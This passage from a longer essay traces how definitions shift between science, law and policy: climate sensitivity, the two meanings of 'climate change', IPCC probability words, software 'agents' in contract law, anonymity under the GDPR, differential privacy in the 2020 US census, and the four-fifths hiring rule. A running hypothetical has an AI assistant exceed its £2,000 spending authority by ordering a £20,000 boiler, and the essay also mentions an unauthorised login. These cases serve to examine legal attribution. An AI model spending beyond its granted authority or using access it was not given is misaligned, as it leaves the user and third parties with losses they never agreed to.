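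The later reports add to an already strong case that the meaning changed. The Charney group called its margin a "probable error", but in 2013 the IPCC called the same range, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66%. Scientists had learned a good deal in the intervening 34 years about why the number was hard to narrow, but anyone who saw the same range in both reports could easily have concluded that they had learned nothing.

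Policy may not have needed the range to stay the same. A simpler explanation for its stability is that scientists still couldn't say how clouds would respond to warming. The range has also moved since 1998, and the negotiations continued each time. In 2010, governments formally adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C, three years after the IPCC raised the bottom of the range and three years before it lowered it again.

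New evidence eventually narrowed the estimated range for climate sensitivity. A major review in 2020 placed the sensitivity near the middle or upper part of the old range, according to a summary quoted in CleanTechnica's *The Best Case Climate Warming Scenario Is So Not Happening* (2020). The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* attribute the narrower 2021 range to better knowledge of climate processes, evidence from past climates and the climate system's response to increasing greenhouse warming. So policymakers probably relied less on the exact range than on the fact that everyone was estimating the same quantity and that the IPCC would update the estimate every few years.

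### An exchange rate for gases

Climate sensitivity has a correct value whatever anyone calls it, as does the count of curves that mathematicians and string theorists compared. Global warming potentials are a closer comparison for agent boundaries. In the late 1980s some countries, especially the United States, wanted a treaty that covered other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide, so negotiators needed a way to compare a tonne of methane with a tonne of carbon dioxide.

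Converting methane emissions into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide requires choosing a time period as well as knowing the physics, because methane traps a lot of heat but leaves the atmosphere much sooner than carbon dioxide does. In the IPCC's first report, a tonne of methane was equivalent to 63 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 21 tonnes over 100 years and 9 tonnes over 500 years. Lahn reports that the scientists presented the three periods "as candidates for discussion", but policymakers soon treated the conversion as a fact about the climate and used it to set emission targets and trade carbon credits.

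Guillemot recounts that in 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain objected that converting methane into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide treated methane from a poor farmer's rice paddy like carbon dioxide from a rich person's car. Their objection was about justice, so better measurements wouldn't answer it. Companies could still trade credits, because buyers and sellers only had to use the same conversion.

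A rule for counting agents might work the same way. If a law charged companies for each agent they ran, someone would have to decide whether a subagent that exists for four minutes counts. Engineers could apply the rule consistently even if they thought it was arbitrary, though companies would probably design their systems around it.

Another set of numbers lost support once their consequences became clear. A box in a 2007 IPCC report gave the emission cuts that developed countries, as a group, would need to make to meet the 2 °C goal. The numbers in the "Bali Box", named after the site of that year's negotiations, became central to discussions about how to share the effort. Then the scientists who had produced them published an analysis of the cuts that developing countries would also need to make. Critics attacked the numbers as unfair, and the box lost its authority.

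Lahn thinks the box failed because people could now see how closely its science and politics depended on each other. Conflicting interests explain at least as much, because developing countries carried no burden under the first set of numbers but had to share it under the second.

### Two definitions of "climate change"

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty behind these negotiations, defines climate change as change that people cause by altering the composition of the atmosphere, on top of natural variability. The IPCC's definition covers "any change in climate over time", whether its cause is natural or human. In 1997 John Zillman, a meteorologist who took part in the IPCC, warned that this difference could cause confusion. If the panel's scientists said that the climate had changed over the past century, they meant only that it was different, but someone who knew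 the Convention's definition would reasonably think they meant that humans had changed it.

Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, argues that the narrower definition harmed policy. He asks readers to imagine a world whose climate is changing exactly as ours is, but because the Sun has brightened slightly. People there would face the same storms and floods, and someone on the coast would still want a strong house and insurance, but the Convention's definition would not count any of this as climate change.

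As a result, the Global Environment Facility, which pays for projects under the Convention, could cover only the extra harm that climate change causes. If climate change accounted for a tenth of the expected damage from floods, a country that wanted a $10 million flood wall could expect about $1 million. It would have to calculate that share and find the other $9 million elsewhere. Some of the poorest countries found the calculation so difficult, and other funders so scarce, that they could hardly use the money.

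Pielke also thinks the Convention's definition biased comparisons between cutting emissions and adapting to the climate. A flood wall protects people from ordinary floods as well as those that climate change has made worse. Under that definition, protection from ordinary floods has nothing to do with climate change, so analysts may leave it out. He points to an IPCC report that counted the costs and benefits of cutting emissions, but only the costs of adaptation. Within the IPCC, the working group on science used the broad definition, the group on cutting emissions preferred the Convention's, and the group on impacts and adaptation used both.

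Pielke quotes a reply from 1996 that the two definitions will often be equivalent in practice, particularly in projections for the next century. If greenhouse gases cause nearly all the change in a projection, it makes little difference whether the definition includes natural causes. Pielke answers that this assumes nothing else has a large effect, and gives land-use change as a possible exception. The 1996 reply is reasonable for a forecast of global temperature, but it doesn't help the country with the flood wall, since people there already need protection from ordinary floods.

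One can also defend the narrow definition as a way to assign responsibility. A treaty under which countries pay for harm they have caused has to separate that harm from the rest. Pielke himself suggests that the negotiators may have wanted to avoid duplicating other work on development and natural disasters. Rich countries also had a reason to limit what they paid for adaptation, and might have found another way to do so under a broader definition. The 2015 Paris Agreement set a global goal for adaptation without changing the Convention's wording, so the definition can't have been an absolute barrier. Pielke was still making his case two decades later in *The Bad Science and Bad Policy at the Heart of the Climate Movement* (2025).

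His strongest point is that a narrow definition creates extra work. If an insurer covered only damage "caused by the agent", the database's owner in the boiler story would have to show how much of the loss the assistant caused and how much the subagent caused before anyone paid for either.

### How likely is "likely"?

The IPCC has tried to prevent misunderstanding by giving ordinary words fixed meanings. The *Summary for Policymakers* from its sixth assessment defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10%, "unlikely" as 0–33%, "likely" as 66–100%, and "very likely" as 90–100%. The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. The panel has a separate scale for confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is and how far it agrees.

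The working groups used these scales differently. In the 2007 reports, the group on physical science relied mainly on the words for probability, and the group on impacts mainly on the words for confidence. The group on cutting emissions used neither and instead described the amount of evidence and agreement. In 2010 a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, criticised the inconsistency. It also found that the group on impacts had expressed high confidence in some statements that were too vague to test or had little evidence.

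Some of the variation made sense, because a physicist can run a simulation many times and count how often the temperature passes a certain level, while an economist who studies carbon taxes has much less basis for putting a probability on what voters will choose in 2050. Requiring both to write "likely" would have made the reports look more consistent, but their judgements still wouldn't have been comparable. After the review, the IPCC issued common guidance that asks all the groups to start from the evidence and the level of agreement, and to give a probability only when they have good grounds for one.

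In a series of experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that ordinary readers tended to interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. For a study published in 2014, they gave sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probability the words conveyed. People tended to read "very likely" as less probable than the panel meant, and "very unlikely" as more probable.

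Printing the numbers beside the words brought people's answers closer to the official meaning. This remedy is unusually easy to apply, and the result suggests that a definition in a footnote or an annex does little for readers who think they already know the word. "Agent" is also a familiar word, so a standard might do better to state what the term includes wherever that matters, as in "the agent (this assistant and any subagents it starts)", than to rely on a definition forty pages earlier.

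### What did permanent institutions add?

Climate scientists needed organisations that would outlast any one project, keep old measurements usable and make modellers repeat the same tests as their programs changed. The Radiation Laboratory could close after the war because its radar sets worked, but climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to find out which of their forecasts was right. As Guillemot points out, a model that reproduces today's climate may still predict a future one badly.

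They also needed governments to take part. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe a small advisory group on greenhouse gases, set up in 1986, that had little money and was arguably too far from the policy process to be effective. The IPCC followed in 1988, under the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and lets delegates weaken the wording, but it makes it harder for a government to reject a finding later. In *A Vast Machine*, Edwards describes the panel as bringing "controversy within consensus", because its reports include the range of expert opinion.

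A permanent institution can also preserve a disagreement. The IPCC revised its estimate of climate sensitivity in 2007, 2013 and 2021, since it needed only new evidence and its members' approval. The Convention's definition of "climate change" has not changed since 1992. Changing it would require amending a treaty with almost 200 parties, many with money at stake in the wording.

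## What happened when lawyers and programmers first shared the word agent?

In the 1990s, lawyers drafting rules for electronic commerce had to decide what to do with the word "agent", which programmers had adopted for a new kind of software without agreeing on what it meant. Lawyers in the United States put the word into law with their own definition, while those who wrote the international rules left it out.

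### Is a payroll program an agent?

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings offered a weak and a strong definition of an agent. An agent meets the weak definition if it works without direct human control, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative. The strong definition adds that designers describe the agent in terms that usually apply to people, such as "belief" and "intention".

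A year later, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions, including one from Wooldridge and Jennings, and found "no general agreement as to what constitutes an agent". They checked several against a payroll program, which they thought a useful definition should exclude. A leading textbook counted anything that could be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it, which includes every program if input counts as perceiving and output as acting. Another definition required action in the real world, which excluded all software.

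In Franklin and Graesser's own definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program is not an agent under this definition because its output doesn't normally change its next input and it stops after each run. A thermostat is one, since the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accepted odd results like the thermostat as a risk of any broad definition, and suggested sorting agents by properties such as whether they learn.

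They also noticed that the existing definitions drew on two everyday meanings of "agent": someone who acts, and someone who acts for another person with permission. They built on the first, reasoning that anyone who acts for another must act. That made sense for classifying software, but it left out permission, which matters a great deal to lawyers.

Franklin and Graesser's definition also left unclear how many agents a system contained. Sumpy, a program that looked after files on a Unix computer, had one part that wandered through the file system, one that compressed files, one that made backups, and one that put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part met the definition, so they described Sumpy as both an agent and a system of several agents. Researchers can accept both descriptions, but an engineer issuing login details has to decide whether Sumpy needs one set or four.

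In the 1999 textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge told students that "agent" still had no universally accepted definition. Researchers broadly agreed only that autonomy was central to it.

### A common language for programs

Some computer scientists tried to standardize how agents communicate through the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began work in 1996. FIPA specified a language in which each message had a label for its purpose, such as "inform", "request" or "refuse", along with details such as its sender, receiver and content. It also set out standard exchanges, including one in which an agent announces a task, others submit bids, and the first agent accepts or rejects each bid. The boiler assistant could have used this exchange to choose a price-checking program.

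FIPA required each agent to have a unique identifier and at least one owner, such as a person or an organisation. A program could meet this requirement without passing Franklin and Graesser's test. Sumpy could have been one agent or four, depending on how many identifiers its programmers gave it. NIST recently called for much the same thing, with each AI agent having its own identifier tied to whoever operates it.

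The meaning of the messages caused more trouble, because FIPA defined it by what agents believe and intend. An agent could properly "inform" another that a boiler cost £2,000 only if it believed this itself and didn't think the other already had a view about it. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can look inside another company's program to check its beliefs. He preferred to define messages by the public commitments they create. If a program offers to sell a boiler for £2,000, anyone with a record of the exchange can see whether the seller kept to that price.

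In 2005, FIPA became part of the IEEE, a large engineering organisation that also sets standards. Researchers kept using FIPA's language, particularly through JADE, a free software platform. But most companies connected their programs through web services, which didn't depend on any theory of agents, so neither businesses nor their lawyers came to rely on FIPA's rules.

### Contracts that no human has read

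Lawyers had a more pressing problem with contracts made by computers. Suppose a carmaker's computer detects that parts are running low and orders more, and a supplier's computer accepts the order. A contract normally requires two parties to agree, but no human at either company has seen this one. Legal scholars considered treating such a computer as a legal person, as the company's agent, or as an extension of the company.

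American drafters called the computer an agent even though they treated it as an extension of the company. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law for US states. It defines an "electronic agent" as software, or another automated system, that can start an action or respond to electronic records "independently", without a human's review. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and explain that its user is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. UETA's definition of a "person" includes companies and governments but not software, so an electronic agent can't be a party to the contract.

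In the ordinary legal sense, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control. The agent owes that person duties, including loyalty, and can generally bind them only within the authority they have given or appear to have given. An electronic agent agrees to nothing and has no duties. UETA's drafters used the word without adopting the law that usually goes with it, and a reader who skipped the comments could easily miss this.

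The drafters also wrote that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The guide treats UETA as part of the legal framework for purchases by today's AI agents.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) used a different term, "automated message system", in the 2005 United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. The definition closely follows UETA's but omits the word "independently". Under the convention, a contract made through such a system isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The convention's explanatory note uses the same example as UETA's comments, a factory whose computer orders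 supplies.

UNCITRAL had decided in the 1990s that "electronic agent" was a convenient phrase but that the comparison with a sales agent was wrong. It was concerned, for example, about rules that limit liability when an agent behaves faultily, which a company might have used to avoid paying for its own computer's mistakes. UNCITRAL wanted the person or company on whose behalf a computer was programmed to be responsible for the messages it sent.

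### Should a program be a legal agent?

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, proposed that courts treat a program that makes contracts as the legal agent of whoever operates it. They thought a program could have this role without being a legal person, and pointed out that Roman slaves, who were not legal persons either, had made contracts for their masters.

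Suppose the boiler assistant has permission to spend £2,000 and orders an industrial boiler for £20,000. If the assistant is only a tool, the order is the user's own, and the user can get out of it only if the law on mistakes allows it. If the assistant is a legal agent, a court would ask what authority the user had given it and what the seller could reasonably have believed about that authority. A seller who knew the boiler was for a small flat might not be able to enforce the order. Chopra and White thought this approach would often place the cost of an error on whoever could most easily have prevented it.

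One objection is that a program can't agree to act for anyone or owe them loyalty. The American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of US law that judges often cite, wrote in 2006 that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense. But that describes existing law, and a legislature could create a different kind of agency for software. The objection that innocent sellers could lose out is harder to answer. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other side, but a program has no money. If the user isn't bound by the contract, the seller may have nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance could help, but someone would have to pay for it.

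Chopra and White's approach would also make agent boundaries matter more. If the assistant passed the purchase to a subagent, a court would have to decide whether the subagent was a separate agent and whether the assistant had authority to appoint it. Agency law has rules about this for people, but people are easier to tell apart than software agents.

### Could "agent" bring lawyers and programmers together?

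In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Multi-agent Systems* (2013), the legal scholar Migle Laukyte hoped that the disputed word could help the two communities work together. Researchers were using multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, to simulate subjects ranging from biology to political science. Laukyte was surprised that so few had simulated law, since law is largely about rules for human interaction. The few attempts included models of how people transfer rights in land.

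Laukyte speculated that a language barrier was partly to blame, and proposed the artificial agent as a boundary object. Software engineers could treat it as a component with its own goal inside a larger system. Lawyers could treat it as a product, or pretend for legal purposes that it was a person. Both would recognise the same thing because they would share the core idea that an agent must be able to act autonomously to some extent. The two communities could then work on simulations of legal rules, and on the legal consequences of what artificial agents do.

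This required an account of autonomy that both groups could use. Laukyte started from the philosopher Immanuel Kant's view that being autonomous means governing oneself by a moral law, so autonomy includes responsibility towards others as well as freedom. Legal systems put this into practice by giving people rights and duties. Computer scientists also thought of autonomy as a kind of self-government, in which an agent controls its own actions and internal states. But the agents of the time could choose only how to reach a goal that someone else had set.

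Laukyte turned this difference into a two-part test. An artificial agent would be autonomous in law only if it could choose its own ends and those ends weren't a finite set. An agent limited to a preset list would be like a person acting under duress, whom the law doesn't hold responsible in the usual way. No existing agent passed, but Laukyte hoped engineers could use the test to see what a legally autonomous agent would have to do, and lawyers could use it as a basis for working out the agent's rights and duties.

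This proposal has several problems. A court would struggle to establish whether a program's possible ends form a finite set. The test also seems to fit legal persons better than legal agents. An estate agent who sells a house pursues the owner's goal and can be a good agent without choosing any other. Most importantly, the shared core doesn't lead both fields to the same answers. A program that plans a week's work unaided is highly autonomous to an engineer, but if someone else set its goal, it isn't autonomous at all by Laukyte's legal test.

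Laukyte also defined boundary objects so broadly that almost anything could be one, even an apple, because the term mostly described an attitude that people take towards an object. Star had objected to such broad use in a 2010 article, and required shared work that depends on the object. Autonomy didn't meet that requirement. Engineers could build shopping software without asking whether it was legally autonomous, and the drafters of UETA and the 2005 convention had already made its contracts valid without answering that question.

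The language barrier may have mattered less than Laukyte thought. A year earlier, in *Software agents as boundary objects*, Laukyte (2012) had asked how people from fields as distant as law and AI could build agent applications together, so some people were already doing it. In the early 2000s, the European project ALFEBIITE included partners from computer science, philosophy, cognitive science and law, and contributed to formal models of trust and to an alternative to FIPA's message language. Legal simulations may have been rare for simpler reasons, such as the difficulty of programming a word like "reasonable", or a lack of customers.

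Laukyte warned that a boundary object could cause conflict if each community insisted on its own meaning. In a later paper, Laukyte compared artificial agents with group agents to ask whether artificial agents could have rights. Most programmers could ignore that question, as could the lawyers writing contract rules.

### A law without the word

When UNCITRAL returned to the subject, it avoided "autonomous" as well as "agent". It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus in July 2024, after several years of preparation. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) records an online event in January 2023 with people who design, operate and use automated systems. The drafters revised their principles using what they learned there, so the two communities did meet to discuss a specific text.

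The model law applies to any "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without necessary review or intervention by a human. Because of the word "necessary", a system still counts if a human happens to be supervising it. The guide explains that the drafters avoided "autonomous" and "decision" because these words might suggest that a system has a will of its own. They also left the term "artificial intelligence" out of the definition, which still covers AI systems.

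The model law recognises one technical distinction, between deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and covers both. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, while the output of a non-deterministic system can vary within a range of probabilities. An engineer can explain this difference to a lawyer without either having to decide whether the system is intelligent.

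The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The buyer of the £20,000 boiler might therefore escape the contract if the seller should have realised that something was wrong. Chopra and White wanted agency law to protect users in much the same situation, but UNCITRAL's article does so without calling the system an agent.

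Avoiding the word "agent" was sensible for deciding whether a contract is valid, because governments could agree on whom an automated offer binds without first agreeing on whether software can have a will. Little was lost in ordinary cases, because the carmaker's order can create a contract under UETA, the 2005 convention and the 2024 model law. The change of name also removed a reason to think agency law applied to the software itself. The model law leaves agency law in place for people, including someone who uses an automated system on another person's behalf.

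A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it, so courts may take years to show how well this one works. There is some reason to expect countries to adopt it. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has spread to more than 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, and the Commonwealth now has a model law meant to help its members adopt the newer texts. UNCITRAL (2026) was also compiling provisions from the 2005 convention, the 2024 model law and its other electronic commerce texts into a single document.

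Cases will be harder when several people could count as users of the same system. Suppose the subagent in the boiler story, which runs on a second company's model, orders a boiler by itself. The householder made the original request, the assistant's maker designed the software that chose the subagent, and the second company may control how its model behaves. The guide lists factors for a court to weigh, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. Under the guide, a person can be the user without knowing about each operation, so the householder could qualify even if they had never heard of the subagent. But the factors may point to different people, and to choose between them a court will need to decide whether the assistant and the subagent are one system or two.

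The unauthorised login is harder still, because the model law covers only the formation and performance of contracts. Even for contracts, it separates whose action something was from who is liable for it. The owner of the trade database would have to seek compensation under other laws.

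## Why did privacy and fairness split computing from law?

UNCITRAL could leave "agent" out of its rules because a contract can be valid whether or not software counts as an agent. Lawyers and computer scientists couldn't avoid "anonymous" and "fair" so easily. Laws on privacy and discrimination depend on these ideas, companies need software that complies, and computer scientists have given both words exact mathematical definitions. The definitions helped settle some disagreements, but others continued after everyone understood the mathematics.

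### When is data anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, or information about someone who is identified or could be, but not anonymous data. Under its explanatory notes, deciding whether someone could be identified involves considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out".

Whether data identifies someone depends on context. The Article 29 Working Party, a group that advised on EU data protection law, explained that a common surname won't identify someone in a whole country but may do so in a classroom. People can also be identified without their names. In one set of nameless location records, knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to pick out 95% of the people. A lawyer applying the test therefore has to ask who might get the data, what else they know and how much trouble they would take.

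Computer scientists approached privacy by studying attacks. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone with enough accurate statistics about a database can reconstruct the records behind them. Three years later, Nissim and three colleagues proposed *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's data can affect what is published. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's record, and let $M$ be a partly random procedure that produces the published results. $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

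$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the results can reveal about any one person.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't, with probability 1/4. One probability is three times the other, so $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1.

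If a share $p$ of the people have taken drugs, the researcher should expect a share of 1/4 + $p$/2 to say "yes". So if 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", the researcher can estimate that 20% have taken drugs. A single "yes" multiplies the odds that a particular person has taken drugs by only 3, which would raise an even chance to 75%. Asking everyone again, with new coin tosses, could raise that factor to 9. Publishers therefore set a total "privacy-loss budget" for everything they release.

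This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, so nobody has to guess which means are reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. But someone still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the GDPR doesn't say what value would make data anonymous.

### Can a legal phrase become a theorem?

The GDPR uses the term "singling out" only once and doesn't define it. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) tried to express part of the term's meaning in mathematics. They began with the idea that an attacker singles someone out by giving a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset.

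No technique can prevent that, because an attacker can succeed by luck. In a dataset of 365 randomly chosen Americans, the chance that exactly one was born on 15 March is

$$365\times\frac{1}{365}\times\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{364}\approx 37\%$$

An attacker can offer this description without seeing any data. Cohen and Nissim therefore compared an attacker's success with that of a blind guesser using an equally specific description. Hardly anyone is a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. If an attacker can isolate people with descriptions like that even 10% of the time, the published data must be revealing information about them.

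They used this definition to test *k-anonymity*, a common technique in which a publisher makes records less precise until each one looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. In 2014 the Working Party had concluded that *k*-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, but it was less sure about differential privacy. But Cohen and Nissim proved that differential privacy prevents singling out as they define it, while *k*-anonymity can make it easy.

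For example, suppose a hospital publishes 1,000 patients' records in groups of five, and the details shared by one group fit only one person in a million. An attacker takes those details and adds a condition that about a fifth of people meet, such as a birthday in the first six days of a month. The chance that exactly one of the five patients meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. Someone who hadn't seen the published records would have about a 0.02% chance of isolating a patient with a description that specific.

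Cohen and Nissim argue that isolating a patient's record matters even if the attacker doesn't know the patient's name or whether the guess was right, because it can be a step towards linking the record to other information. The Working Party had also said that identification doesn't require a name. Cohen and Nissim treat their test as a minimum, since two releases that each pass it can reveal a person's record when someone combines them.

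One could instead treat the Working Party's verdict on *k*-anonymity as part of the legal meaning of "singling out". Cohen and Nissim reject this because, as far as they know, no mathematical analysis supported the verdict, and because they think any attempt to define privacy as whatever a particular technique provides is bound to fail. They make a good case against treating *k*-anonymity as a general guarantee, but a regulator judging one hospital's records must still ask whether anyone is reasonably likely to attack those records.

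In July 2026, the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to replace the 2014 opinion. Under the draft, data is anonymous if it passes three tests, one of which is that nobody can isolate a record. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis. According to the commentary *Anonymisation After SRB*, the draft doesn't specify when to use *k*-anonymity or differential privacy. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) points out that organisations needn't reassess data they properly judged anonymous under the old opinion, so some datasets that relied on *k*-anonymity may still count as anonymous.

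### A translation that worked

Lawyers and computer scientists had more success with FERPA, a US law that protects students' records. Its regulations cover information that would let a "reasonable person in the school community", without personal knowledge of the circumstances, identify a student with reasonable certainty. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* (2018), Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues turned this standard into a game. An attacker sees the published statistics and tries to guess a private fact about a student, such as a failed exam. The statistics are safe enough if the attacker guesses only slightly better than someone who hasn't seen them.

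They then proved that differentially private statistics meet this requirement. FERPA helped because it describes the attacker and their goals in some detail, which the GDPR doesn't. Where the law was ambiguous, the team made cautious assumptions so that the proof would hold under a wide range of interpretations, and the lawyers and computer scientists didn't have to agree on which one was correct.

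The proof shows that differential privacy is enough to satisfy their model of FERPA, but not that a school needs it. The added noise might make the statistics useless for a school with small classes. Someone also has to check the model against the law, which OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, teaches as a separate step.

### What did people think a census figure was?

The US census determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and officials use it to draw electoral districts and distribute money. By law, the Census Bureau can't publish data that identifies anyone. In 2018 it announced that it would use differential privacy to protect the 2020 census, which led to a dispute. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022) examines that dispute through interviews, meetings and court filings.

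The bureau had been altering its data since 1990. Its methods included swapping, in which it exchanged an unusual household with one from a nearby area. It kept the details secret to stop people undoing the swaps, so outsiders couldn't measure the errors they caused. After the 2010 census, a team inside the bureau tested how well the old methods worked. According to Nanayakkara and Hullman in *What's Driving Conflicts Around Differential Privacy for the U.S. Census*, the team solved a system of equations to find individual records consistent with the published tables, then tried to identify people by matching the records to commercial data.

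With differential privacy, the bureau could add random noise and publish exactly how it did so. It expected census data users to welcome this openness, and asked which figures they needed most. They said they needed all of them, and many hadn't known that the bureau altered its figures at all.

The bureau's scientists thought of published figures as estimates, and of a confidential file of edited census responses as the closest thing to the truth. Many data users, such as academics and local officials, treated the published figures as the truth. In 2019 the bureau released trial data made by running the new system on the confidential file from 2010. Outsiders could compare this only with the published 2010 figures, so they couldn't tell how much of any difference came from the new noise and how much from the old swaps.

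Lawyers thought of the census as a count. The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration", and redistricting lawyers expected one official set of numbers. Computer scientists wanted to see the system's raw noisy figures, including negative and fractional populations, to check the errors. Some lawyers feared that releasing these as a second dataset would complicate redistricting.

The bureau had decided early that the new system would produce records of whole people, mainly because its other software needed them. That decision caused most of the complaints about quality. If the noise adds three residents to each of five empty city blocks and subtracts three from each of five others, the errors cancel out. But a block can't have −3 residents, so the system has to change the negative figures to zero, and the ten empty blocks end up with 15 residents between them. If the state's total is fixed,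 other places have to lose 15.

To reduce such errors, the bureau added less noise, which meant accepting a larger $\varepsilon$. For the redistricting data it chose 19.61, which allows a factor of more than 300 million in the formula above, compared with 3 in the drug survey. That is an upper limit, so the real protection may have been much better. But a paid expert witness in Alabama's lawsuit against the bureau told the press that the inventors of differential privacy regarded such a high value as "pointless". The whole-number format that had made the data easier for lawyers to accept also made it harder for computer scientists to check. Specialists who might have defended the system wouldn't fully endorse it without the unprocessed figures, which the bureau hadn't released.

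The bureau tried to explain itself through computer code, newsletters, webinars and meetings, but relations got worse. Most data users had no use for the code. When the bureau explained that the 2010 figures had been flawed too, many felt cheated, because it had asked them for years to trust those figures. The explanation corrected a real misunderstanding, but it also took away the only benchmark data users had without replacing it. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) concludes that boundary objects can't connect distant communities by themselves, and that trusted experts have to help each community adopt them.

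Some critics understood the figures better than the bureau's defenders acknowledged. *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, a reply to boyd and Sarathy by Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), argues that one can study a policy's effects without perfect data, and points out that swapping hadn't changed the total population of any block in 2010. That answer works well for population totals, but less well for a block's racial make-up, which swapping could change. One of the two researchers it replied to had worked on OpenDP, which may have made their account more sympathetic to the bureau, though boyd and Sarathy checked their drafts with 54 people from different sides.

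Even perfect communication would have left a conflict, because people who fully understand differential privacy can still want different values of $\varepsilon$. A mayor wants exact figures for a small town because its funding depends on them, while a tenant with more people at home than the lease allows wants the figures vague enough that the landlord can't find out.

### Can data be personal for one company and not another?

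Differential privacy depends on how data is produced, whereas the EU's highest court has held that whether data is personal can depend on who receives it. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The board replaced their names with codes that only it could match to the names, and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the board should have told people about the transfer.

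In September 2025 the court ruled that people's opinions are information about them, but that coded data isn't always personal data for whoever receives it. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The board therefore couldn't avoid this duty by arguing that Deloitte didn't know who the people were.

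The ruling could affect records of AI agents. Suppose the boiler assistant gives its subagent a code instead of the user's name. The subagent's log might then be personal data for the assistant's maker, which can match the code to the user. It might not be personal data for the second company, if that company has no reasonable way to find out who the user is. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines allow for such differences. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), organisations can consider what each recipient could realistically do, or use a simpler, stricter test that assumes every recipient could use any available technique.

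In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that it would depend on whether a specific organisation could identify the person. The EDPB and the Supervisor objected that the change went beyond the court's ruling. They argued that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

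National governments sided with them. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, but one of its lead negotiators had already opposed the change, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026).

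Better wording might have met the objection about clarity, but companies and the people described in their data also had conflicting interests, which Carlile calls a pragmatic gap. If coded data doesn't count as personal for a company, the company avoids the cost of complying with the GDPR, and the people described in the data lose rights against it. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, urged lawmakers to reject the whole package, even after an early compromise had removed some of the changes EDRi considered most dangerous. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

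### Two kinds of fairness

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule* for hiring. If an employer's selection rate for one group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of discrimination. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and fails the test, but it may still win in court by showing that its selection method is necessary for the job.

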